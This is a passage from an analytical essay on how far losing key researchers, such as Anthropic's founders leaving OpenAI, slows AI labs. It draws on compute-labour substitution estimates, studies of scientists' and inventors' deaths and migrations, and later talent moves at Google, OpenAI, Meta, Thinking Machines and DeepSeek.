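Here x depends on how small an experiment can be and still be informative. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, so the sensible reading is something near zero. (The 0.1 in the worked case stands in for a value of that kind.)

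Whitfill and Wu then repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Data or method | Using compute | Using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different way of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences on pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 is just below 1, which implies that compute and labour are complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards covers the period closest to Anthropic's founding, but it rests on 16 observations and has a standard error of 0.67, so it is too imprecise to show whether the true figure is above or below 1.

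The data are rough because the headcounts include people who do no research, and much of the pay data comes from job adverts and sites such as Glassdoor. The model also treats all labour as identical, which rules out by assumption the possibility that a few people were exceptional.

The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, so the second estimate in effect measures only whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when labour became relatively more expensive.

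They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over time, and it probably did. Rethink Priorities' figures for GPT-3 imply that preliminary experiments and failed attempts used about three times as much compute as the final run, not a third as much. Neither estimate is therefore a good guide to OpenAI in 2021, but the disagreement is useful because the ratio depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

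### SlowCorp

With so little data, some people have turned to thought experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares an ordinary future AI company with an imaginary one called SlowCorp. The H100 in the table is an Nvidia chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 |
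| Their quality | All at the median of a frontier company | A normal mixture, including some of the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

If compute alone set the pace, NormalCorp and SlowCorp would make equal progress. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. Greenblatt argues that if slower and weaker researchers would slow a company down that much, faster and better automated researchers should speed progress up enormously.

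The slowing-down half of the comparison is more relevant to Anthropic's founders, but it changes time, staff numbers and researcher quality all at once. The fiftyfold cut in time is by far the largest change, and the departures from OpenAI did not reduce the time available to those who stayed. Greenblatt assumes that cutting the workforce to a fifth divides its useful labour by 5^0.7, or about three, because people in large teams duplicate work and get in one another's way. On the same assumption, losing a tenth of the staff reduces useful labour by 7%. Greenblatt also thinks that the quality of the best researchers matters more than that of the median. This claim is the most relevant to losing Brown or Kaplan, but the post offers no evidence for it.

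One reader commented that the comparison in *Slow corporations* attacked a straw man, because serious believers in a compute bottleneck mean a limit on the number of near-frontier experiments, not on total computing power. The reader also doubted that endless experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have produced RLHF or reasoning models, arguing that such models were too weak to learn these things. Greenblatt replied that ideas such as the transformer had kept working as models grew, so small experiments must have some value. Another commenter guessed that companies usually test a new method within a factor of 100 of full scale before relying on it.

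Another objection was that AI companies have organised their work around their present mix of people and chips, so one that suddenly became SlowCorp would struggle. A company that had always been that way would have automated more of its routine experiments and designed its training runs to finish faster. OpenAI's loss of staff in December 2020 was also sudden, though far smaller, so by this argument the harm should have been greatest in the first months and then faded.

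Greenblatt has also proposed a simple formula, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses to study the company's recent progress:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This production function has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which falls between Whitfill and Wu's two results. Cutting labour by 10% slows progress by 5.6%, which a laboratory could offset with 14% more research compute. These figures depend on exponents chosen by judgement. Tadepalli's main point is that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, so an observer who looks only at the researchers gives them too much credit. The same caution applies to OpenAI after 2020, when its staff and compute both grew quickly.

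### Where the efficiency gains came from

Another approach is to look at which discoveries reduced the compute needed for training and who could have made them. Hernandez and Brown, two of the people who left OpenAI, found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

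An earlier study estimated that the algorithmic efficiency of language models improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated the sources of this gain by training small models, removing one modern improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together produced less than a tenfold gain.

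Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes that save more as models grow. One was the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM. The other was DeepMind's Chinchilla correction to the scaling laws of Kaplan and McCandlish, which told developers to train smaller models on more text. At the compute levels typical of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues put the gains at

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

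for the transformer, the correction and everything else. The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The large figures are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters, and small errors in the measured trend for LSTMs would change them a lot.

Neither of these big gains came from Anthropic's founders, and the second corrected their own work. But this method counts only savings in compute, so it leaves out persuading an organisation to spend more and keeping a huge training run from failing, which were some of the main things Amodei and Brown did.

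Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, reached a different answer for 2019 to 2025, partly because the transformer was already in use by 2019. They combined each year's best public training recipe with each year's best public collection of text, trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better text had made training 12 times more efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times more efficient. They caution that careful text selection probably helps small models most, and that the model improvements were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible.

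Researchers who improve training data seem easier to replace than those who invent a new architecture. Much of the work is filtering text, training a model on it and checking whether the results improve, which many competent engineers could do if they had the chips. If most of the progress came from better data, computing power and patience mattered more than rare insight, at least in pre-training.

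Gundlach and colleagues' result suggests that a laboratory short of compute may throw away good ideas, because an idea that helps only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that some of the measured gains would disappear if compute stopped growing, but thinks the effect is small when a company compares its models from one year to the next. In an invented example, a new model is about 3.3 times as efficient as the old method at the new scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale, so the ideas keep most of their value.

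### What Anthropic's founders said in 2026

Kaplan and McCandlish returned to the subject in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models over time, in response to a similar disclosure by Pachocki at OpenAI. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times GPT-3's total, to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

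Kaplan's data also show that models can become more capable without better pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training.

McCandlish said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses for training, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms rather than compute alone, but stressed that compute is still an important foundation for research. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he has no access to their figures.

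The 10²⁶ figure covers the training of released models but not the experiments through which Anthropic learned how to train them, so a company could have a low figure by this measure after using far more compute for research. Kaplan and McCandlish are also not neutral about the value of clever researchers. Still, they disclosed commercially useful information to make their point, and their claim that algorithms matter a great deal fits the other evidence. The claim is weaker evidence about who has to invent the algorithms, since by 2026 Anthropic had thousands of employees and AI did a growing share of the research.

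### Carrying this back to 2021

In 2021 far fewer people worked on the research, and they did nearly all of it themselves. Greenblatt's penalty for large teams grows with the size of the workforce, so each person in a group of about a hundred probably added more than each person in a group of 4,000 would. Experiments near the frontier also cost much less than they do now, so a shortage of compute would have been less severe.

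A survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, the Georgetown technology policy centre, also found that more of them said talent limited their choice of projects than said compute did. But most AI researchers were not training giant models, and the heaviest users of compute were the most worried about getting enough of it. OpenAI's language team was also a heavy user of compute.

Spending gives a much lower estimate of what labour was worth. Projects like GPT-3 spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. If a laboratory buys each input until another dollar on either brings the same progress, and the elasticity is 1, labour's exponent equals its share of spending, or 1/17. Losing a tenth of the labour would then slow progress by only 0.6%. This estimate is probably too low. The compute figure includes the final training run, and laboratories could not hire all the experienced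 people they wanted at the going rate, so salaries understated what those people's work was worth.

Companies also lacked different things. Google's problem was judgement, because it had the chips for a giant language model before it had leaders who wanted to build one. At OpenAI, GPT-3 took more than half of the compute, which left other projects short. Anthropic started without a computing cluster or much staff, and needed people who could do a lot with a limited budget.

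Some researchers ease a shortage of compute rather than add to the demand for it. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, doubling x, which measures how much researchers can learn from small experiments, has the same effect as doubling the compute for experiments. The scaling laws raised x. So even if compute was the main limit in 2021, losing Kaplan and McCandlish could have slowed OpenAI more than losing two ordinary researchers would have.

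By then, though, the scaling laws were public, and others were working on further improvements of that kind. Within 15 months of the split, DeepMind published the Chinchilla correction to the laws, and a team led by Microsoft researchers, with co-authors at OpenAI, published a method for choosing a large model's settings by testing them on a small one.

An elasticity near 1 seems the most reasonable guess for OpenAI, since its researchers could learn a lot from small models but not everything. With Greenblatt's exponents, losing a tenth of its labour for a year would have delayed OpenAI by about three weeks. If the people who left had each done the work of three people, the delay would have been nearly two months.

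## What happens when leading scientists and founders are lost

Estimates of how far the departures delayed OpenAI depend on a guess about how much more capable the people who left were than their colleagues. Economists have measured what happens in other fields when a leading person is lost. They avoid ordinary resignations because people often leave organisations that are already in trouble, which makes the later decline look like a result of their leaving. Instead, they study losses caused by sudden deaths, political dismissals and the collapse of a country, which have much less to do with how the work was going.

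### Coauthors of scientists who died

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. It followed 5,267 of their coauthors, all of whom taught at American medical schools, and matched nearly every one with a researcher of similar experience and output whose own eminent coauthor was still alive.

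After the death, the coauthors published about 8% less than the comparison group, with papers in frequently cited journals counting for more. Part of that drop was the loss of joint papers with the dead scientist, but the coauthors' other work also fell by about 5%. The gap became statistically significant only after three or four years, and the coauthors showed no sign of recovering.

Close collaborators did not lose significantly more than people who had written one or two papers with the dead scientist, and colleagues at the same institution did no worse than those elsewhere. Overlap in research subject seems to have mattered more. The published coefficients imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose research overlapped most with the dead scientist's, compared with 6% for the rest.

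Azoulay and colleagues infer that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. They found no sign that the losses were worse when the dead scientist had sat on committees that award grants, which counts against the theory that eminent scientists mainly help their friends get grants. They call their case circumstantial and couldn't rule out other kinds of favour, such as influence over journal editors.

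### Co-inventors and their colleagues

Jaravel and colleagues studied more ordinary people, 4,714 American inventors who died aged 60 or younger. They compared 14,150 of these inventors' surviving co-inventors with 13,350 co-inventors of similar people who had not died. Eight years after the death, the first group was earning 4% less than they otherwise would have. Their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower.

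Most of this loss was joint work that never happened. Averaged over the years after the death, the number of patents fell by about 9%, but by only about 3% excluding patents that named the dead inventor. The life scientists' coauthors had lost more of their independent work, perhaps because the scientists who died had been an unusually good source of ideas for them.

How much a survivor's earnings fell also depended on who had died. This table divides inventors into quarters by their earnings three years before the death and gives the average effect on the survivor's yearly earnings.

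| Earnings of the person who died | Survivor in lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −$2,652 | −$1,301 | +$1,298 | +$902 |
| Second quarter | −$3,573 | −$2,798 | −$810 | −$1,308 |
| Third quarter | −$5,656 | −$4,151 | −$3,243 | −$2,939 |
| Highest quarter | −$6,566 | −$5,132 | −$4,853 | −$7,037 |

Many of the individual figures are imprecise, but the pattern is fairly consistent. Losing a highly paid partner cost survivors at every level several thousand dollars a year, while losing someone paid much less than themselves had no clear effect. If the same holds in AI laboratories, losing Kaplan would have hurt his collaborators more than losing a junior engineer.

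Survivors whose employer had many other inventors in the same specialty nearby found new partners faster, but they lost just as much. The loss also grew by about the same amount with each year since the pair's first joint patent, roughly doubling when that time was four years longer than average. So an employer can fill a vacancy quickly and still wait years for the new partnership to become as productive as the old one. This weakens any argument that treats a plentiful supply of applicants as proof that someone is replaceable.

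Jaravel and colleagues found no harm, however, to people who had worked for the same employer as the dead inventor but never patented anything with them. The 13,828 such people they followed, all at firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, became slightly more likely to be employed and produced slightly more patents, possibly because they got promotions or resources that would have gone to the person who died.

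### Universities that lost their scientists

In 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and others from German universities, and some departments lost many people at once. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger 2012) covers all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at those universities from 1925 to 1938. It found that scientists who kept their jobs didn't publish less when their departments lost more or better colleagues, even outstanding ones.

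Coauthors were again an exception. Jaravel and colleagues cite Waldinger's estimate that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Most people in a university department don't write papers together, so losing a colleague can badly affect a few of them without affecting many others.

The departments themselves did much worse. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissals with the damage from Second World War bombing. Losing 10% of a department's scientists lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output varied), and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

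These two results may seem to conflict, but a department's output includes the work of the people it has lost. Suppose the remaining scientists carry on exactly as before, and each replacement does a fraction q of the lost scientist's work. Then

fall in output = share of work lost × (1 − q)

When a university loses the people who produce a tenth of its work, output falls by 10% if it hires nobody, but by only 2% if it replaces them with people who are 80% as productive. The lasting damage in Germany therefore suggests that universities went for years without hiring people as good as those they had lost.

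German universities were in an unusually bad position to replace the scientists they lost. The Nazi government had dismissed scientists across the whole country at once and barred many of the best candidates from university jobs. OpenAI was growing fast and could recruit from other companies and countries. Waldinger also found that losing the most eminent scientists did the most harm. But he warned that research now depends far more on expensive equipment, so his finding that people mattered more than buildings is weak evidence about whether people mattered more than computer chips in 2021.

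### Scientific fields after a leader's death

Even if a scientist's coauthors and university suffer, researchers elsewhere may take up the same questions. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this by studying the deaths of 452 leading life scientists. They used software to group papers on closely related subjects into subfields, and compared 3,076 subfields in which the dead scientists had been active with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

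In the subfields that lost a leader, the leader's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had been writing only about 11% of the papers, so the combined effect is

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%

This is close to the 5.2% overall rise that Azoulay and colleagues measured directly, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. After five years, the extra papers from non-collaborators had fully offset the decline in collaborators' papers.

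Most of the growth came from people who had done little work in the subfield before. They took on its central questions but drew on more recent research from elsewhere, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Hardly any of the dead scientists had controlled grants or journals, so they had probably not been keeping rivals out deliberately. Newcomers may have been reluctant to compete with someone so accomplished. They also seemed less likely to enter subfields where the dead scientist's friends sat on funding committees.

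This recovery is less complete than it sounds, because the counts leave out the dead scientists' own papers, both before and after the death. A subfield could therefore appear to recover fully despite losing everything its leader would have written. The newcomers' total output also did not rise. They wrote more in the subfield that had lost its leader and less in others, so at least part of the recovery came at the expense of other subfields. OpenAI similarly moved Pachocki and others from reinforcement learning to language models.

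### When scientists arrive from abroad

Migration lets economists study the opposite case, in which a field suddenly gains people. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to a 2012 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians by how much their research overlapped with Soviet work.

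The American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with Soviet mathematics became less productive after 1992. They were more likely to move to a lower-quality institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write a paper of major importance. The work of the Soviet mathematicians who arrived made up for what the Americans no longer produced, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased the total. If a field has a limited number of jobs, each able person who arrives may mostly displace another, and the field would then lose little when one of them left.

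Chemists who fled Nazi Germany had a very different effect. In *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared patenting by American inventors in the fields of chemists who emigrated to America with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields because they attracted new researchers, rather than making existing researchers more productive.

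One likely reason for the difference is money. Universities had few spare posts for mathematicians in the 1990s, whereas companies could profit from employing more chemists. AI in 2021 was more like chemistry, because investors were willing to pay for new laboratories and their staff. Anthropic's early recruitment of physicists such as Bai and El Showk is consistent with this. But some of these recruits would have joined another AI laboratory, and an economist would need a comparison group to estimate how many.

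### Firms that lose their founder

A young firm may have more trouble replacing a founder than a university has replacing a senior scientist. Becker and Hvide found that firms whose founding entrepreneurs died had lasting falls in sales and were less likely to survive than similar firms that kept their founders. A young firm often has no obvious successor, and the founder may be the only person its investors and customers know well.

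This is good evidence that founders matter to their own firms. It doesn't show how much customers lose when a firm closes, because they can buy from a competitor. If a rival picks up all the sales, losing a founder who was essential to the firm hardly affects the industry.

Anthropic's investors and staff had joined largely because of the people in charge, so the company might well have failed if Dario Amodei had died in 2021. But OpenAI and Google would still have been building language models, and Anthropic's engineers could have gone to work for them. Anthropic also had seven founders, several of whom could have run at least part of the company, so losing one would probably have done less damage than losing a sole founder.

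### Why the losses differ

The loss is smaller when there are more ways to adjust. A scientist who loses a coauthor has to build a new working relationship, and having a similar colleague nearby is not much help for the first few years. A young firm is in much the same position if it depends on its founder for everything. A larger institution can hire a replacement, although how well this works depends on who is available. A field has the most ways to adjust, because people can move into it from neighbouring subjects without being recruited.

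These findings are compatible because the same person can be irreplaceable to a few colleagues, expensive for an employer to replace, and barely missed by the field five years later.

### What carries over to OpenAI and Anthropic

For OpenAI employees who had worked closely with the founding group, the split was a lot like the death of a collaborator. OpenAI and Anthropic were competitors with secrets to protect, so most of the old collaborations had to end, even between people who remained friends. University scientists, by contrast, can keep writing papers together after one of them moves, and some inventors keep working together across companies.

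The four builders of GPT-3's models and training infrastructure who did not join Anthropic each lost three colleagues at once. Suppose each loss cost them 9% of their output, about the average fall in patents among co-inventors, and that the losses compound:

1 − 0.91³ ≈ 25%

This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how the losses combine. The figure could be too low, since Jaravel and colleagues found larger effects when the survivors had all worked with one another as well as with the person who died. It could also be too high, because patents take a long time and GPT-3's builders had known each other for only a few years.

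Only three of GPT-4's 18 core pre-training contributors had co-authored the GPT-3 paper. Many of the others were more like the inventors who shared an employer with someone who died but had never worked with that person directly, and those inventors did slightly better afterwards. This may partly explain why OpenAI lost so many of GPT-3's leaders without an obvious setback.

Some of the harm might also not have appeared by the time OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4, only about 20 months after the split. The life scientists' coauthors took three or four years to fall clearly behind. But Jaravel and colleagues found that the losses built up slowly mainly in technologies where inventions take a long time. AI research moves quickly, so a serious loss should have begun to show within a year or two.

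The founding group also chose to leave, and the quarrels behind that choice would have made it harder to work together if they had stayed. Clark's complaint about the time they spent persuading colleagues suggests that OpenAI was already getting less from them than it might have. An economist who treated their departure like a sudden death would exaggerate the damage to OpenAI, because they would be comparing it after the split with a harmonious company that no longer existed.

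Anthropic's founders kept working on the same problems after they left OpenAI, so for the field their departure was almost nothing like a death. Baghai and colleagues found that inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt, but that the decline was smaller where colleagues could stay together. The founders moved together and kept many of their most valuable working relationships, so the field lost much less than OpenAI did. It may well have gained once they had recruited and trained others.

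Deaths are a closer guide to what would have happened if the founders had given up AI altogether. The evidence from the life scientists' subfields suggests that others would have taken over most of the founders' questions within about five years. That is a long time in AI, and someone who brought a discovery forward by even one year would still have greatly affected the pace of progress.

Newcomers might also have been slower to fill the gap than they are in biology. In their study of subfields, Azoulay and colleagues warn that access rules probably favour insiders where research needs expensive equipment, and they leave open whether their results apply to industrial research. A biologist who changes subjects can often use the same laboratory, but someone outside the large AI companies in 2021 needed millions of dollars' worth of compute to train a frontier model. The people most likely to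 take over the founders' work were therefore already at OpenAI, Google or DeepMind, and would have had to give up other work to do it.

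## Later departures and hiring drives at AI companies

The leading AI companies have lost and hired senior people many times since 2021, sometimes paying very large sums to hire them. These moves are more like the founding of Anthropic than a biologist's sudden death is, but they are harder to interpret, partly because companies tend to go on hiring drives when they have fallen behind.

### Google and the inventors of the transformer

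Eight people wrote Google's 2017 paper introducing the transformer, and by the end of 2023 all eight had left the company. Most started companies. Łukasz Kaiser went to OpenAI, where he became one of the seven leaders of the research behind o1.

Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021, after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded Character.AI, which offered chatbots to the public. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay about $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's technology. Shazeer returned with his co-founder and some of their staff, and became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models. According to the Wall Street Journal, people at Google widely saw his return as the main reason for the deal.

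The $2.7 billion is weak evidence that Shazeer was irreplaceable. Much of it went to Character.AI's other shareholders, and Google also got a licence and several more researchers. The sum was only about ten days' profit for Google's parent company, Alphabet, so a modest chance that Shazeer would make Gemini noticeably better could have justified it.

Google kept building strong models in the meantime. It announced the first Gemini in December 2023, when none of the eight worked there, and the largest version was about as good as GPT-4, which had come out nine months earlier. PaLM, from April 2022, is poor evidence because Shazeer was one of its authors. Google could draw on DeepMind's researchers, an advantage few employers could match. Its main weakness in 2021 was its reluctance to release a chatbot, and replacing Shazeer with an equally good engineer would not have changed that.

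### OpenAI's losses in 2024

OpenAI lost more of its leaders in 2024 than in the winter of 2020. Sutskever, the chief scientist, left in May. Schulman left for Anthropic in August. Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned in September, on the same day as Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, who ran post-training. Radford, who had started the GPT series, left in December.

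OpenAI still released better models. That December it announced o3, which did much better than its predecessor, o1, on hard problems in mathematics and programming. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and OpenAI was still one of the leading laboratories in late 2026. Many users found GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, only modestly better than its predecessors. OpenAI's staffing may have had little to do with this, since Anthropic's pre-training loss also hardly improved between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, over much the same period.

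OpenAI was better able to absorb these losses in 2024 than it had been in 2020. It had well over a thousand employees, up from somewhat more than a hundred, and Pachocki and Chen had already led large projects there. OpenAI's leaders were therefore replaceable partly because the company had spent several years training possible successors.

Safety research recovered less well. After Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI broke up the team that he and Sutskever had led, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and he joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI a little earlier, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety had gone. As with Olah's field after the first split, OpenAI could have hired more people with the right skills, but its leaders did not continue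 the work in the same form.

### Murati's new company

Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati launched in February 2025, is the closest parallel to Anthropic's founding. Like Dario Amodei, she was a senior OpenAI executive who took a group of colleagues with her. Schulman became her chief scientist after only a few months at Anthropic.

| | Anthropic | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2021 | February 2025 |
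| Early recruits from rivals | 15 from OpenAI, counting the founders | About 30, from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and others |
| First large funding round | $124 million | About $2 billion |
| First large model | Claude, trained by spring or summer 2022 | Inkling, released in July 2026 |
| Time taken | 15 to 18 months | 17 months |
| Co-founders lost | None of the seven by late 2026 | At least three in the first year |

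Both companies took about a year and a half to produce a large model, but Inkling was further from the frontier. It was probably the best model from outside China whose weights anyone could download, though several such Chinese models were better. It also relied a good deal on Chinese work, using DeepSeek-V3's architecture and some training text generated by a model from Moonshot, a Beijing start-up.

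So experienced people and sixteen times as much money were not enough to repeat what Anthropic had done. That could mean that Anthropic's founders were unusually good, or equally that the task had become harder. In 2021 a new laboratory had to catch up with one company's year-old model, whereas by 2025 several rich companies were releasing better models every few months. Murati's company also had a slightly different aim. Its first product, Tinker, helped customers adapt existing models.

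Anthropic's founders also stayed together better than Murati's group did. Andrew Tulloch, one of her co-founders, left for Meta in October 2025, and Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI the following January. Anthropic's founders had fewer tempting offers in 2021, when hardly anyone was offering as much money for people like them, so their closeness only partly explains their loyalty.

### Meta's attempt to buy a frontier team

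In 2025 Meta tried to buy a frontier team. Its Llama 3.1 model had been close to the frontier the year before, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed developers. Business Insider reported soon afterwards that only three of the 14 people credited on the first Llama paper still worked at Meta. Several of the others had gone to Mistral, a French company that two of them had helped to found. These departures don't clearly explain the disappointment with Llama 4, since some of them happened before Meta built Llama 3.1.

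In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, contacted many researchers himself. Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The press reported even larger packages for a few people:

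| Person | Previous position | Reported offer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang | Head of Apple's foundation models team | More than $200 million over several years | Joined in July 2025 |
| Matt Deitke | Co-founder of a small start-up | $125 million, later raised to $250 million, over four years | Refused the lower offer and accepted the higher |
| Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $1.5 billion over six years | Refused at first, then joined in October 2025 |
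| Others at Thinking Machines Lab | Researchers and engineers | $200 million to $500 million over four years | Refused at first |

Meta disputed the reports about Tulloch and his colleagues. The largest figures depended on shares, bonuses and staying for years, so they were not ordinary salaries. Even so, Meta was offering far more than AI researchers had ever earned.

When Zuckerberg announced the new division, he named eleven other recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the start-up Sesame. They included Jack Rae, who had returned to DeepMind after working at OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became the division's chief scientist. Meta had therefore recruited several people who had recently helped build some of the best models in the world. At least two other recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks.

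In October 2026, a little over 15 months after Zuckerberg's announcement, Meta introduced Muse Wonder. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it 44 on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

### Why Meta still trailed

Meta was not quite as far behind as the index suggests. The score of 44 was for the ordinary version of Muse Wonder, and Meta also had a more capable version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta runs free apps for billions of people, so it also had good reason to make models that were cheap to run. Its low-cost model, Muse Ember, scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task. But Meta had said it wanted to build superintelligence, so it probably would have released a model as good as Claude if it had one.

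A shortage of compute is an unlikely explanation. Meta spent about $70 billion on data centres and other long-lived equipment in 2025. Some of this was for advertising and its other products, but few companies could afford as many chips.

A lack of shared experience is more plausible. In the earlier sum for the GPT-3 team, each person produced one unit of work alone and each pair who had worked together added 0.1. Zuckerberg's eleven recruits made 55 pairs, but only 22 of those pairs had come from the same company, 21 from OpenAI and one from DeepMind. If those were the only pairs with shared experience, then

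new team: 11 + 0.1 × 22 = 13.2

the same people after working together: 11 + 0.1 × 55 = 16.5

The new team would have started with 20% less output than it could eventually reach. This is only a rough estimate, because some of the other pairs had met at earlier employers and some of the 22 had probably hardly worked together. The recruits also had to work with Meta's existing staff, some of whom earned far less for similar work. Meta reorganised its AI teams several times that year and cut about 600 jobs in October, which probably made it harder for people to settle in.

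The recruits could bring their judgement and experience, but not their old employers' code, data or records of failed experiments. They had to rebuild these while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept improving their own. By 2026 those companies were also doing research with their best models, some of which outsiders could not buy. A company that started behind could therefore have hired equally good researchers and still fallen further behind.

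Meta may also have failed to hire the people it most wanted. Altman said in June 2025 that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, though he had an incentive to say so whether or not it was true. The researchers most attached to their colleagues or their employer's aims were presumably the least likely to leave for money, and some of them may have been the hardest to replace.

We don't know how Meta would have done without the new recruits. Muse Wonder might have scored 30, or Meta might have given up on frontier models. But Meta, a very rich company, hired dozens of experienced people and was still well behind more than a year later. Anthropic's founders had at least one advantage that was hard to buy, a working team with several years' head start.

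The companies that lost people to Meta didn't noticeably suffer. OpenAI released GPT-5 within two months of losing the seven people on Zuckerberg's list. That was too soon for their absence to affect the model much, but OpenAI was still well ahead of Meta in 2026. So it may have been easier for OpenAI to replace an individual researcher than for Meta to assemble a whole team.

### DeepSeek's home-grown team

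DeepSeek got close to the frontier with a staff made up largely of recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. Liang Wenfeng, who made his money in quantitative trading, founded the company in 2023. In a 2024 interview he said that the top 50 people in the field might not be in China, but that perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself.

Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, later traced the careers of about 200 people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, usually briefly, so the company had some access to foreign expertise.

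In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best American models of the time. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming, four months after OpenAI first released a version of o1. DeepSeek did this without hiring o1's inventors, and spent far less than Meta would spend on recruits that summer.

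This is strong evidence that able newcomers could learn to build very good models within a couple of years, but weaker evidence about whether they could invent new methods. DeepSeek's researchers contributed important ideas about how to train models cheaply, but they knew from o1 that training a model to reason at length would work. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have made catching up easier. Anthropic's founders had similar help from published work in 2021, but nobody had yet released a ChatGPT or an o1 for them to learn from.

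The graduates DeepSeek hired soon became expensive. In 凤凰网's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026), a survey of job moves at Chinese AI companies, a recruiter called Allen says that a core DeepSeek employee who changes jobs can expect 20 million yuan a year, or nearly $3 million. Yet very few of them have left to start companies, and the first did so only recently. Like Anthropic, DeepSeek seems to have built a team that rivals would pay a lot to hire but whose members mostly don't want to leave.

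### Two hundred people in China

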